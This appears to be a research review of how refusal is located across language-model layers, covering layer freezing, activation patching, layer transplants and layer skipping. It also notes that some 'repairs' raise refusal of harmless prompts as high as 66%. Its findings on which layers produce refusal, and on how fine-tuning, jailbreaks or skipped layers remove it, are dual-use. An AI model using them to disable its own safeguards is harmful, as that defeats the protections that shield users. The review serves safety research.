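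Freezing did help when there were few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues chose their own layers to freeze in the six chat models and tested small amounts of harmful data on four of the models. All four refused more on average with those layers frozen than with the same number frozen elsewhere. The researchers recommend the method for a company whose customer's dataset accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

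They had chosen those layers by looking for the depth at which they could restore refusal. They ran the original and retrained models on the same text and replaced the retrained model's hidden state at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly when they did this at about layer 15 of 32. When they froze layers 0–17 and repeated the training, the model still lost its refusals, but the depth for restoring them moved to layer 27 or 28. The depth therefore depended on which layers the training could change, rather than on a fixed location for refusal.

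Refusal can depend on a low-dimensional direction in the hidden states. But Lee and colleagues recovered little refusal in Llama-3.1-8B when they wrote back only the refusal direction, and restored it when they wrote back the full hidden state.

### Harm recognition comes apart from refusal

Zong and colleagues counted refusals, so their transplants can't show whether the copied layers detect harm or turn that detection into a refusal. Work since 2025 suggests that safety training mostly affects the second step. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak although the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

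*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of models, each made up of a pretrained model and its post-trained version. It measures how well each layer's updates distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how much more the MLPs write towards refusal when the prompt is harmful. Post-training increased this extra writing in all 18 pairs, and the researchers conclude that it mainly strengthens the writing and changes recognition less. In the median model, the last quarter of the network supplied 23% of the writing before post-training and 64% afterwards.

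That agrees with Zong and colleagues about the importance of MLPs but seems to disagree about depth, since their best block lies in the first half. One explanation is that late MLPs produce most of the refusal, but only when earlier layers supply the right signal. Copying only the late layers into a sibling without safety training would then add few refusals. The RealSafe results fit this fairly well, because layers 16–19 added more refusals once layers 8–11 were in place. The Llama pair fits less well. As expected, its second half produced almost no refusals alone, but its first half did well without the safety-trained late layers.

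Kompella and Mahajan found a similar order in Sarvam-30B, with harm detectable in the middle layers and the refusal signal added in late ones. Harmful and harmless prompts were most separated at layer 9, with a Cohen's d of 0.95. The length of the difference vector between refused and answered prompts grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, though some of that growth may just reflect longer hidden-state vectors.

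### The clearest layer may not be the most influential

If harm can be detected at one layer but refusal is produced at another, the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts could be a poor place to intervene. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports an example in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers ranked layers by how well they separated the prompts, then tested the candidates with two interventions, one of which checked whether the model now refused a harmless prompt. Layer 7 separated the prompts better than layer 10, but both interventions worked at layer 10 and never at the same strength at layer 7.

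*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different method. It alters the part of the hidden state associated with harm, one layer at a time, in a Gemma and a Llama model. The change had only a small effect on behaviour at the layers with the clearest separation, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 17 in Llama, so separation did not predict the effect of intervening.

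How steeply a harm signal rises at a layer may predict the effect of intervening there better than separation does. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) chose the layer where the signal rose fastest, usually around layers 14–18 for jailbreaks. Intervening there changed the refusal rate by about 34 percentage points, compared with 5–8 points at layer 4 or layer 30. The signal rises steeply at layers that add to it, but separation can also be high at layers that only carry it forward. However, layers 4 and 30 are far from the chosen layers, so beating them is a weak test. Comparing the chosen layer with its neighbours would show whether the steepest rise identifies the best layer or only the right part of the network.

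### What interventions can miss

Two kinds of intervention can give opposite answers when layers back each other up or depend on each other. Suppose a model has two layers, A and B, that can contribute to refusal:

| What refusal requires | Add A to a model with neither | Disable A in a model with both |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer | Refuses | Still refuses |
| Both layers | Doesn't refuse | Stops refusing |

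Suppose two layers, A and B, affect refusal. If either is enough to produce it, adding A alone makes A look important, while disabling A alone makes it look irrelevant. If refusal requires both, adding A alone has no effect, while disabling it stops refusal. The transplants add layers, so a block with a low count may still be essential in combination with another block. They also can't show that the safety-trained model needs layers 8–11, because other layers in that model might produce refusal without them.

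*SafeDepth* (2026) tested what happened when the model skipped a single layer after layer 16, where harm was already readable with an AUC of 0.946. The model still refused in 170 combinations of prompt and skipped layer, but in six it gave a harmful answer instead of refusing. Most of these refusals therefore didn't depend on any one of the skipped layers, but the six reversals show that a later layer can determine whether the model refuses even after harm has become readable.

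Later layers can also undo a change, as in Kompella and Mahajan's single-pass experiment. The change affected the layers in between, but a test of the output alone would not have detected it.

An intervention may also do more than intended. When Zong and colleagues copied all the MLP weights in the RealSafe pair, the hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts but also 33 of 100 harmless ones. The safety-trained model had refused all of those harmless prompts, so the rate on ordinary prompts would be lower. In a more extreme case from Lee and colleagues, one attempt to repair a model raised refusal of harmful prompts to 98% and refusal of harmless ones to 66%. Counting only refusals of harmful prompts would make the repair look nearly perfect. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, changing Llama's final layer left almost all the answers empty, and an empty answer isn't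 a refusal even though it contains nothing harmful.

The definition of refusal also affects the result. Lee and colleagues scored about 91,000 answers to harmful prompts, both by searching for explicit refusal phrases and by using a safety classifier to judge whether the answer was unsafe. The two methods disagreed on about 11% of answers, and in nearly all of these cases the classifier judged the answer safe although it contained no refusal phrase. The share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% in the six models with frozen layers, and most of them included a legal or ethical warning. Counting refusals would miss this effect of freezing on the models' behaviour.

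The place where a model computes something may not be the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined this for facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. The layer that looked most responsible for a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. The researchers also point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary, that it was the best one to edit, or that editing works better where the evidence for a location is stronger. Facts and refusals may work differently, but Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments and the two tests of separation suggest that the warning applies to refusal too.

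The obvious way to test learned layer weights is to intervene at the layers with the largest weights, but neither GRACE nor AQI does this. GRACE bases its case for layers 12–20 on the weights and on cluster scores, and Borah and colleagues chose the layer for their copying experiment by its AQI score. The newer intervention studies chose layers in other ways. Zong and colleagues tried every block, Lee and colleagues looked for the depth where refusal returned, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* followed a measured signal. A direct test would make the same-sized change at every layer of one model and check whether the effect on refusal rises with the learned weight. The weights would need to be trained on refused and answered prompts, because there is no particular reason to expect weights trained on exam questions and attacks to predict refusal.
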